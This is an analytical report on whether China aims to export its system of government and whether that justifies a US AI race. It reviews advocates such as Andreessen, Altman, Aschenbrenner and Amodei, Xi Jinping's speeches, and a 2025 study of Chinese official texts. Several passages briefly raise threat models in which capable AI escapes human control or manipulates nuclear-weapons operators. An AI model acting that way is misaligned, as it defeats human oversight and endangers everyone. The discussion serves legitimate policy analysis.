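# Does China Want to Export Its System of Government, and Does That Justify the American AI Race?

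## What does the claim say, and what would it need to show?

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949. It allows no rival to compete for national power, and it controls the army, the courts and the press. American officials, senators and technology executives often say that this system will spread to other countries if China overtakes the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, the export claim is that China seeks to make other countries adopt its system of government, and that the United States must therefore win an AI race.

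In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) sets out the usual reasoning. If China masters AI first, its surveillance systems and control of information will spread around the world "with irresistible momentum", so moving faster than China matters most. People who reason this way see little need to ask what American AI is for, because they expect American values to follow from American technical success. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, thinks they are mostly wrong.

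The claim matters because people use it as a reason to build powerful AI quickly and with few rules. The website of the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance". In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models warned that the bill would give China the lead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

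### The China model, AGI and "winning"

The "China model" usually means one-party rule by the Communist Party combined with state-guided markets, strong policing and control of information. An older label, the "Beijing Consensus", comes from a 2004 paper by the writer Joshua Cooper Ramo. He was mainly describing a way to develop an economy, based on constant experiment, fairly shared growth and independence from the great powers. Ramo contrasted it with the "Washington Consensus", the market-friendly advice that poor countries got from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the US Treasury.

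Scholars disagree about whether there is a Chinese model at all. Arco Escriche (2025), in *China in the EU's Southern and Eastern Neighbourhoods*, notes that the term has no clear definition, and that critics think China's path is hard to copy because it grew out of improvisation in unusual circumstances. Some Chinese scholars also object to the idea. The economist Zhang Weiying argued in a 2018 speech that no distinctive model explained China's growth since 1978, and that talk of one would only alarm the West. Peking University removed the speech from its website after it circulated widely.

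The definition matters because a country can adopt one part of the China model without the rest, so anyone who says a country has adopted the model needs to specify which part. Ethiopia's government, for example, wanted to learn how a state can steer fast growth. In 2013, when Chinese influence in Ethiopia was high, South Korea's development institute was running a knowledge-sharing programme with almost all of Ethiopia's ministries. State-guided growth is not unique to China.

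Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Many people in Washington treat reaching AGI first as winning the race, but "winning" has at least three meanings in this debate.

A lead in AI can mean having the best model, and that kind of lead is short. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months.

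Winning the AI race can also mean having the most widely adopted technology. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and loses if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. The administration's plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, calls for spreading American systems, hardware and standards abroad. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) compares the contest for adoption to a marathon and the contest for AGI to a sprint.

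The most dramatic meaning is a decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough for one state to overpower or dictate to the others. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, defined it as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination".

Speakers switch between these meanings, and the export claim depends heavily on which one they mean. A three-month lead on a benchmark gives Beijing no control over other countries' constitutions. Wide adoption of Chinese models would give it customers, influence over technical standards and perhaps some leverage. Only a decisive lead would let it dictate how other countries govern themselves.

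### Five things that "export" can mean

"Export" is just as ambiguous, since it can refer to at least five different activities. *China's AI strategy all about serving the state* (Asia Times, 2024) uses it for the sale of surveillance systems, which it calls part of a strategy to export China's "governance model". *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) describes China as exporting a set of proposed rules for AI.

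Imposition means making another country adopt the China model by force, threats or covert interference. The standard example is the Soviet Union, which used its army's presence in Eastern Europe after 1945 to install communist governments there. Democracy Digest's *How AI became the autocrats new toolkit* summarises the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that China "is not foisting" its model on an unwilling world. The nearest Chinese cases are Hong Kong, where Beijing forced its political controls on an unwilling population, and Taiwan, which it threatens. Beijing regards both as Chinese territory, so they are weak evidence about its plans for countries such as Brazil or Kenya.

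Promotion means deliberately persuading or training foreigners to admire or copy the model. *A world unsafe for democracy?* (Foot, 2021) describes how China invites foreign party and government officials to study subjects such as poverty reduction and "the management of public opinion". Foot, an international relations scholar at Oxford, adds that researchers still need to find out who attends, whether they have real influence, and whether anything changes when they go home.

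Supply means selling or giving tools that the recipient may use for repression. Asia Times reports that Chinese firms helped build a nationwide facial recognition system in Zimbabwe, officially to fight crime, and that activists fear the government is using it for political monitoring. If they are right, this is a serious harm, but one that Zimbabwe's government chose to inflict with equipment it wanted.

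Influence by example means that other governments copy China on their own initiative. Vietnam may have modelled its cybersecurity law on China's, but in Foot's judgement it would "undoubtedly" have adopted similar tactics without a Chinese precedent. Internet controls have also spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, as well as to Iran and Russia, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes this mainly to domestic politics. So a foreign law's resemblance to a Chinese one is not enough to show that China caused it.

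Norm-shaping means changing international rules and standards so that nobody penalises autocracies or presses them to reform. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to write the rules for AI with the support of developing countries. A democracy such as Brazil can join such a body without adopting China's system of government.

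Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. In *Soft power beyond liberal democracy*, Bader and Loughlin (2026) review research on how authoritarian practices spread and similarly distinguish between causes, which can be coercion, active assistance, or a visible example. They add that attraction is neither necessary nor sufficient for that spread. A government may admire China and change nothing, or come to behave like China for its own reasons.

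Some political scientists set a much stricter test. Tansey (2016), in *The problem with autocracy promotion*, reserves the term "autocracy promotion" for cases where a state clearly intends to strengthen autocracy abroad and acts largely out of an ideological commitment to it. With this definition in mind, Arco Escriche examined Chinese conduct in seven countries around the European Union between 2010 and 2024 and found that China mostly accommodated whichever side won, including the new democratic leaders in Tunisia. The main exception was Syria, where China's vetoes at the United Nations helped the Assad government, but even there Arco Escriche thinks the motive was a general opposition to foreign-backed regime change.

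The export claim is a prediction about what China would do with far more power than it has now, so it has to rest on what China's leaders want. Someone could fairly call this test too strict for judging harm today, where effects matter more than motives, since an activist being watched in Harare is no safer if the company that sold the camera had no ideology.

### The argument in six steps

Spelled out in full, the argument from Chinese intentions to American policy runs like this:

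1. China wants other countries to adopt its system of government.
2. It would use force or pressure to bring that about.
3. A lead in AI would give it the means.
4. American speed would prevent that lead.
5. That speed requires light regulation.
6. The harm avoided is greater than the risks that the race adds.

Each step needs its own evidence, and if any one is false, the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is fairly confident of every step and gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then about 26 percent (0.8⁶). At 90 percent each, it is about 53 percent. An advocate can correctly reply that a one-in-four chance of preventing a worldwide dictatorship is worth a great deal, but that reply depends entirely on the comparison of harms in the last step.

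In public, people usually debate China's intentions and take the rest of the claim for granted. Drexel says people "almost always" leave the contours of this contest unexamined. Transformer found that many influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley treat the race as fact. The American plan is also premised on a race, yet it has only three substantive references to China, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*.

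Specialists disagree even about China's intentions. *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes an aggressive Chinese effort to "corrupt and destabilize democracies". The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss holds that the Party's first concern is its own survival. She said at a Stanford seminar, covered in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, that the Party's success makes autocracy more viable and its own example more appealing, but that its strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world". Foot finds the debate too polarised, since Beijing wants both active approval of its system and protection from criticism. The harsher reading is still mostly about weakening democracies, which is bad but falls short of making them adopt one-party rule.

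A government may also want other countries to adopt its system without being willing to coerce them. Many governments would like the world to resemble them, but few would fight for that. China's record alone can't show whether it would use coercion, because a state may hold back only while it is weak, and Foot allows that China's ambitions may grow as opportunities arise. So the advocate needs some reason to expect coercion from a much stronger China, and the sceptic needs some reason to think its restraint would last.

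The step about means requires a decisive lead, which would be very hard to achieve. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other states can probably keep rough military parity. Drexel and Graylin both doubt that either country will get far enough ahead, and note that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. They would be wrong if an AI could improve itself faster than people could improve it, so that a lead of a few months grew into one that nobody could close.

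Whether American speed would prevent a Chinese lead depends partly on whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal. China's main national AI strategy does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and concentrates on putting AI to use across the economy. But the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares a similar Alibaba figure, spread over three years, with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in a single year. At most one side can win a race to superintelligence, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes, and even a fast-moving United States might not be the winner. Speed is also not the only possible way to stop a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model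 to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest.

To justify light regulation, the argument needs to estimate how long stricter rules would delay American companies and compare that delay with the size of the American lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but a moratorium is the extreme case. A rule that makes companies test a model before release might delay them by weeks or hardly at all. Graylin notes that China regulates its own AI industry heavily. Even someone who believes the worst about Beijing's intentions can consistently support stricter regulation. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are in a contest of values and still calls for more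 American regulation, because it sees predictable law as one of America's advantages.

The hardest part is comparing the harms. Hurried development raises the odds of misuse, accidental military escalation and humans losing control of a very capable system, which Kahl and Mitre call the "race to the bottom" in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The step about means makes the comparison harder, because an AI strong enough to cancel out a nuclear arsenal is also the kind that would be most dangerous to build in a hurry. The central criticism in *The Manhattan Trap* is that the assumptions that motivate the race also imply that it is extremely dangerous. If the AI is assumed to be weaker, the race is less dangerous, but China would also have less power to impose anything.

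None of this refutes other reasons for wanting an American lead, such as military defence or economic growth, which do not depend on China exporting its system. In a milder version of the export claim, China uses no force. Its AI spreads because it is cheap and good enough, and brings censorship and surveillance with it. Drexel finds this more plausible than conquest by superintelligence. But racing faster to AGI would do little to prevent it, because a country that picks a Chinese system on price needs a cheaper alternative. Drexel worries that slightly more sophisticated American products would still lose to cheap authoritarian ones.

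## Who has argued for the AI race on these grounds?

The best-known statements of the export claim come from people who build AI, invest in it or sell it to the military, and from a few politicians. All of them think China must not win, but they are not all afraid of the same thing. A critic of the race has sorted such statements into three fears, which are easier to keep apart with names:

- Conquest: China uses AI to take over other governments, possibly including the American one.
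- Prestige: China becomes so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, as many have copied America's.
- Entrenchment: China's rulers use AI to secure their own regime, so that no outside pressure can dislodge it.

Entrenchment would be terrible for people in China, but it would not change other countries' governments. Advocates often give evidence of entrenchment and then warn of conquest without showing that one would lead to the other.

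### Andreessen and Cruz

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published an essay of nearly 7,000 words on the firm's website on 6 June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, called it a manifesto. Andreessen spends most of the essay arguing that people worry too much about AI, and he dismisses fears that it will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or widen inequality. He considers the greatest risk to be that China wins "global AI dominance".

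Andreessen says China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". He says China intends to spread this vision wherever it powers 5G networks, lends money under the Belt and Road (its programme of building and lending abroad) or offers apps such as TikTok. He wants the West to drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

Andreessen's argument is closest to the prestige fear, though nobody in his account admires China. In his account, countries buy a phone network and political control comes with it. He ends by warning that a "much darker Chinese vision" could displace "our way of life", which sounds more like conquest, and he doesn't explain how a network contract in Africa would lead to that. On China's intentions, he says the Chinese are "very clear about it" but quotes no Chinese official. The networks, loans and apps show that China has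 ways to reach people abroad, but not that it plans to use them to spread its politics. His "full stop" is also hard to reconcile with China's main AI strategy, which is mostly about the economy.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the same shift between two sentences. He has said that the winning nation's values will be reflected in AI, and that if China wins, AI will be "a tool for global surveillance and control". The first claim is about prestige, since it concerns whose values end up in a product that everyone uses. The second is about conquest, or something close to it. Hollywood films spread American values around the world without giving Washington control of the audience, so Cruz needs to explain why AI would be different. He offers no evidence about Chinese intentions in either sentence.

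The policy conclusion came from *Winning the AI Race*, a 2025 Senate hearing that Cruz chaired. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a statement from the hearing that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

In a 2026 post quoted by Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that AI safety is in danger if any country except America gets to "set the global standard". Taken literally, this rules out Britain and Japan as well as China. The claim is about which country should be in charge, so it would apply equally if China were a democracy.

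### Altman, Karp and Wang

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published his version of this argument in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*, reports Altman's view that the world can have either AI led by the United States and its allies, which spreads the benefits, or AI that authoritarian regimes use to "cement and expand their power", and that there is "no third option".

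Altman groups "cement" and "expand" together, though the first means entrenchment and the second means conquest. He specifically warns that authoritarians could force companies in America and elsewhere to hand over user data, and could develop new cyberweapons. Both would be serious, but neither amounts to making another country adopt one-party rule.

Altman's evidence about China's intentions is thin. He cites Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's goal of leading in AI by 2030. Putin doesn't speak for China, and Washington also wants to lead the world in AI. Altman has used the threat of Chinese AI before. According to Transformer, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded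 that it was a sales pitch. The 2024 article may still be right, but this history is a good reason to want evidence beyond Altman's word. OpenAI used the same contrast between democratic and autocratic AI in its 2025 submission to the White House.

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to armed forces. Transformer quotes him as saying that "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", and that America has to dominate. This is a clear example of the conquest fear. The choice he presents only makes sense if one side gets a decisive lead, and he doesn't argue there that this will happen.

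In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company with military contracts, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang called himself a "China Hawk", according to Just Security. He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and that the country quickest to build new technology into its armed forces wins.

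That is a warning about losing a war. It may well be right, but it would apply equally to a rival with no interest in how other countries run themselves. Spending figures are evidence of China's capabilities but not of its intentions.

Wang's emphasis soon changed. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. They argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier advertisement about winning. They also warn that the West depends on Taiwan for its best AI chips and would lose access to new ones if China invaded. Beijing openly threatens to use force against Taiwan, so the evidence of intent is much better here than for exporting its system of government. They propose making more chips at home to reduce this dependence.

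### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Unlike Karp, he tries to show how a lead in AI could become decisive.

Aschenbrenner's main example in *The Free World Must Prevail* is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

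Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would do the work of a vast number of scientists and engineers and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a country one to three years ahead in AI would be decades ahead in weapons. It might be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of only months could be enough.

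The argument is weakest where it assumes that a lead in AI would quickly become a military lead. The coalition had spent decades building and testing its weapons and training people to use them. For Aschenbrenner's argument to work, AI must speed up manufacturing and testing as well as research. He expects robots to do this, but he admits that nobody knows how far practical obstacles would slow the process.

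He is more candid than the others about what China would do with such a lead: "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He then lists reasons to fear the Party. It still honours Mao Zedong, whose rule killed tens of millions. It put a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed Hong Kong's freedoms, watches and censors its population, made Xi Jinping ruler for life, and threatens to take Taiwan by force. He also says it seeks "a China-centric world order".

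Most of this list shows how the Party treats people it already rules or claims to rule. That is some evidence of how it would act abroad, since a government willing to do these things at home is unlikely to have many scruples elsewhere. But only the last item concerns the rest of the world, and a world order centred on China could mean anything from other countries deferring to it in trade disputes to China installing their governments. Aschenbrenner concedes that the Party might "behave responsibly on the international stage", but argues that nobody should count on it.

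Aschenbrenner is much less guarded in *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last part of the series, where he writes that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". He predicts conquest without qualification here, although he had said that he didn't know what the Party intended. In an interview that Dubach quotes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said the stakes include "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives". If an American victory could destroy the Party, Beijing has its own reason to race, even if it has no wish to export its system.

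Two other parts of his argument are reasons not to rely on speed alone. He wants America to have a large lead partly so that it can use some of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment to make the systems safer. He also thinks American laboratories are so badly guarded that China could steal their most important methods or the finished models. If so, moving faster without better security would help China too.

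### Amodei's entente strategy

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Amodei set out the most detailed plan that any of these advocates has offered for winning. He calls it the "entente strategy", a name he credits to a forthcoming RAND paper. It works like this:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips and scales up AI quickly.
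2. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
3. It turns the resulting lead, which may be temporary, into military superiority. This is the stick.
4. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. This is the carrot. Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
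5. Its worst adversaries end up isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

Amodei hopes that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, with democracies permanently on top.

Amodei gives two reasons why democracies need the upper hand. One is to avoid "being overpowered by authoritarians", which reflects a fear of conquest. The other is to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, which reflects a fear of entrenchment. His plan doesn't openly require China to become a democracy. Transformer summarises it as an offer to convert or face a stronger military, but that goes further than Amodei's wording, which asks adversaries only to "give up competing with democracies".

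Still, he expects the pressure to reach inside those countries. Democracies could provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. This is a plan to use a lead in AI to change how other countries are governed, which is what people who make the export claim accuse China of wanting, though many readers will like the idea. The essay gives no evidence that China has a matching plan. Amodei mainly observes that trade failed to make China more liberal.

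The physicist Max Tegmark replied within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West adopts the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Since nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, he calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He favors developing controllable AI tools at full speed and holding back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe.

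Tegmark's objection applies even if the worst interpretation of Beijing's intentions is correct. It depends on how likely people are to lose control of AGI, which he and Amodei disagree about. Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks people will probably avoid it if they act carefully.

### The argument about enforcers

Amodei published a sequel on 26 January 2026, which Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world. The sequel contains the advocates' best argument.

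Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could remove this limit on their power. Software could read everyone's messages and list all who disagree with the government. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen, and chatbots could influence a person's opinions over years. Aschenbrenner made a similar point in 2024, arguing that a leader could have a robot army and police force that always obey, with "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". Such a dictatorship might never end, unlike those of the past.

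Amodei then turns from entrenchment to conquest. "Worse yet", he argues, a country with a big enough lead could also overpower other countries. He expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. He doubts that nuclear weapons would be a reliable defence, because AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. Or a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda so gradually that there is never a clear moment to retaliate. He fears that conquest and entrenchment together could produce "a global totalitarian dictatorship".

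He could have drawn a stronger link between them. Ruling a hostile foreign population takes a great many soldiers and local collaborators, which is one reason occupiers give up. If machines can do the policing, occupiers will need fewer of both, and a government that would otherwise never have tried to impose its system abroad might try.

In this form, the argument hardly depends on what Beijing wants today, because leaders change their minds and their successors may be worse. If a dictatorship could become permanent and worldwide, even a small chance of that justifies a lot of effort to prevent it. Amodei's evidence fits this argument. He cites China's AI skills, its autocratic government, its surveillance of Uyghurs, its sales of surveillance technology to other autocracies and its suspected use of TikTok for propaganda. He says he singles China out because it combines ability with autocracy,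 and "not out of animus". He offers no document or speech in which China's leaders say they want to remake other governments.

The argument also applies to any government that has the technology, and Amodei accepts this. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and then AI companies such as his own. He wants democracies to have AI for defence, but with firm limits, including a complete ban on using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. In 2024 he wrote mostly about how democracies could win, but by 2026 he was also worried about what they might do afterwards. A critic in Current Affairs calls his picture of democracies battling autocracies "childlike", which seems unfair given that ranking.

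His language on China has become harsher. He writes of an "existential imperative" to stop the Party from taking the lead, and warns that it could "possibly conquer us militarily". He says democracies should not sell China any chips, chip-making tools or data centres. The Trump administration wants to win by getting the world to use American technology. He finds this absurd when it means selling chips to Beijing, and compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period falls within those years.

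Amodei and Andreessen both say China must not win, but they want quite different policies. Andreessen wants AI everywhere as fast as possible. Amodei wants a chip embargo, limits on what democratic governments can do with AI, close scrutiny of AI companies, and some regulation, which he says should be narrow.

The argument about enforcers also depends on the machines obeying, but both Amodei and Aschenbrenner warn that nobody can yet reliably control very capable AI. A dictator who replaced the police with such systems would be taking a big risk, though one might do it anyway.

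A narrow American win also wouldn't prevent entrenchment. If the United States builds powerful AI a year before China does, the Party still gets its robot police a year later. To stop that, America would have to keep the technology from China indefinitely or use its lead to interfere with how China is governed. Amodei moves towards the second option when he suggests that democratic intelligence services use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese leaders who read that would have good reason to speed up their own AI development.

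## What do China's leaders say they want, and how far can it be believed?

Andreessen and Amodei both predict what China would do with AI, but neither quotes a Chinese leader saying that other countries should adopt China's system. Xi Jinping, who has led the Communist Party since 2012, has said a lot about what China offers the rest of the world, and both sides of the debate cite the same few speeches.

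### "A new option"

Xi made the statement that best supports the export claim on 1 July 2016, the Party's 95th anniversary. He said that Party members and the Chinese people were confident of "providing a Chinese solution to mankind's exploration of better social systems", according to SHINE's *95 years on, ‘Never forget the past’*. The words "social systems" matter because they cover more than infrastructure and economic growth. Six days later, *中国方案(zhōngguó fāng'àn)* (2016), an explainer in the state-run China Daily, listed the features of this solution. They included a ruling party that represents the majority of the Chinese people, as well as sustainable development and a friendly attitude in international affairs.

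In October 2017, Xi told the Party's national congress that China's system was "blazing a new trail for other developing countries to achieve modernization". He said it offered "a new option" to countries that want to develop faster and stay independent, according to China Daily's *Socialism with Chinese characteristics enters new era* (2017).

Six weeks later, on 1 December 2017, he seemed to take some of this back. He told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that China would neither import foreign models nor export its own. "We will not ask other countries to copy the Chinese practice," he said, according to Xinhua's *China will not 'export' Chinese model* (2017). He also said that China is "not seeking hegemony or global expansion", according to CGTN's *Xi*, a report by Chinese state television's international arm.

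These statements can be reconciled, since Xi held China up as an example and ruled out only imposing its model on other countries. His assurance is less convincing if it is taken to mean that China won't promote its model. The meeting brought together nearly 300 parties from more than 120 countries, and the state magazine Beijing Review (2017) used its coverage to advertise China's experience, writing that the challenges of the country's economic transition could "serve as a reference for ruling parties elsewhere". CCAS's *CHINA-UNITED FRONT* also records an observation by Zheng Yongnian, who then directed the East Asian Institute in Singapore, that by saying China would not export its model, Xi had acknowledged that it has one.

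Those who think China does export its system put most weight on the "new option". Edel and Shullman (2021), in *How China Exports Authoritarianism*, take it as a message to foreign leaders that they can have growth without answering to their people. Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in the Council's podcast episode *Exporting Authoritarianism* that it is "really easy" to know Xi's motives, because he has published books of his speeches. But she concludes from them that he wants to lead the reform of global governance and end the American alliance system. Those are ambitions for power, and China could achieve both without changing how any other country governs itself.

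Xi talked about "better social systems" to his own Party and gave his assurance to foreigners, so the assurance may have been for show. *What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) reports some evidence against this. In an internal speech in 2023, where he had less need to reassure foreigners, Xi again praised China's policies as a model of growth for developing countries but stressed that the model could not be exported. However, the Party can choose which internal speeches outsiders get to read. "Could not be exported" is also a judgement about what would work, and a leader could believe it while still wishing the model could be exported.

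### Kang, Wong and Chan's study

A handful of quotations can't settle what a government wants, since a leader who gives hundreds of speeches will have said something to suit everybody. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, three international relations scholars, tried to get around this by studying the record in bulk. Their article *What Does China Want?* (2025) came out in the Summer 2025 issue of the journal *International Security*. It draws on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. The introduction, which Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* republished, names three main sources: the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*; its policy magazine, *Qiushi*; and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. The authors used software to track what these sources say about China's goals over time, and concentrated on three phrases:

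- "Struggle" (斗争, *douzheng*). This can sound like a call to fight America, but according to a reader's review on the website of the podcast Sinica, the authors found that it overwhelmingly refers to problems at home, such as corruption and poverty.
- "The East is rising and the West is declining" (东升西降). Analysts in Washington often quote this as a statement of ambition. Kang and his co-authors found it in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They think it describes a trend, and that leaders mostly use it to argue for a stronger state at home.
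- "No intention to replace the United States" (无意取代美国). Xi often says this straight after the line about East and West, and the authors complain that Western commentators leave it out.

English translations often use "struggle" for both *douzheng* and a milder Chinese word, *fendou*. A note in the translation of Xi (2026), *Speech at the Ceremony Marking the 105th Anniversary*, explains that *fendou* is struggle toward something and *douzheng* is struggle against something. The study traced *douzheng*, so its result doesn't come from mixing the two.

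They also studied the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, and found that the main theme was cooperation. They then closely read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers, in Chinese and English. None expressed a wish for China to become a hegemon, a state powerful enough to set the world's rules alone.

The paper concludes from this evidence that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". It argues that China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and that its leaders worry more about trouble at home than about expansion. The paper calls China a status quo power, meaning one that broadly accepts the existing international order. It also argues that the American military build-up in the Pacific is unnecessary and could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent.

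Kang and colleagues support this with history, which is harder to fake than a speech. They point out that the Qing empire, which fell in 1912, covered 13 million square kilometres at its height, while China today covers 9.42 million and does not demand most of the difference back. In the 1960s China gave up more than 500 square kilometres to settle its border with North Korea, and in 1999 and 2000 it signed border treaties with Vietnam. Giving up land is a sacrifice, so this is good evidence that Beijing will sometimes compromise. But these concessions all date from when China was much weaker.

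The paper also says that China "is not exporting ideology". One reason it gives is that the Party calls its system "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which suggests that the system is specific to China. The paper accepts that Chinese leaders present the Belt and Road partly as a way to build support for China's development and governance models, but argues that the real purpose is to win backing for China's territorial claims, above all on Taiwan.

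The export claim is the part of the paper's conclusion with the least evidence. None of the three phrases the paper traces is about other countries' political systems. Its evidence mostly concerns whether China wants more territory or America's position, and a government could want neither and still want more one-party states. A study of the phrases "Chinese solution" and "new option" would have tested the export claim more directly. The argument from the name "socialism with Chinese characteristics" is also weak, because Xi described that same system in 2017 as a new trail for developing countries.

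Chinese state media covered the study favorably. Within weeks, CGTN (2025) reported that the study describes the Chinese model as "explicitly national and not intended for export". Beijing would welcome that conclusion whether or not it was true.

### The letters of 2026

A year later the same journal published four critical letters and a reply from the authors, under the heading *Correspondence* (2026). The letters came from Rush Doshi, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou, and Andrea Ghiselli with Todd Hall.

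Ghiselli and Hall object to counting terms because "focusing on frequency can miss crucial pieces of evidence". They argue that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms that Beijing usually uses when it attacks America. *China's Threat to Global Democracy* quotes one such euphemism from 2003, when Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao told the Foreign Ministry that "Western hostile forces" were plotting to westernise and divide China.

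The objection most weakens the finding about the 176 speeches, because they were all chosen from speeches that name the United States. If Xi is polite when he names America and harsh when he doesn't, the sample makes him look friendlier than he is. The objection should affect the close reading of 290 speeches less, because someone reading a whole speech can recognise a euphemism.

Doshi worked on China policy in the Biden White House, and his book *The Long Game* is one of the article's main targets. According to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, he argues that the article cherry-picks evidence and treats an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Minran Liu, the international relations lecturer who wrote that summary, thinks this criticism is important but should be applied to both sides. Many analysts treat both China's military build-up and its anger at American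 deployments as proof of ambition, and even its fear of containment can be read as a sign that it has ambitions worth containing. Liu asks what evidence would change these analysts' minds, because if nothing would, they have assumed China's intentions rather than studied them.

The most basic objection, from Gruffydd-Jones (2026) in *Correspondence*, is that the data show only what China says it wants. The original authors had conceded that "it is impossible to know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric", but argued that the words are at least what Beijing wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that this is still not the same as what the leadership believes.

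Pekingnology defends the paper on this point, arguing that once a government has taught a peaceful message to schoolchildren and to 100 million Party members, contradicting it becomes politically difficult. The argument has some merit, but a government that controls the press can also describe an attack as self-defence. Russia's leaders denied for months that they would invade Ukraine, and then told Russians that the invasion was defensive.

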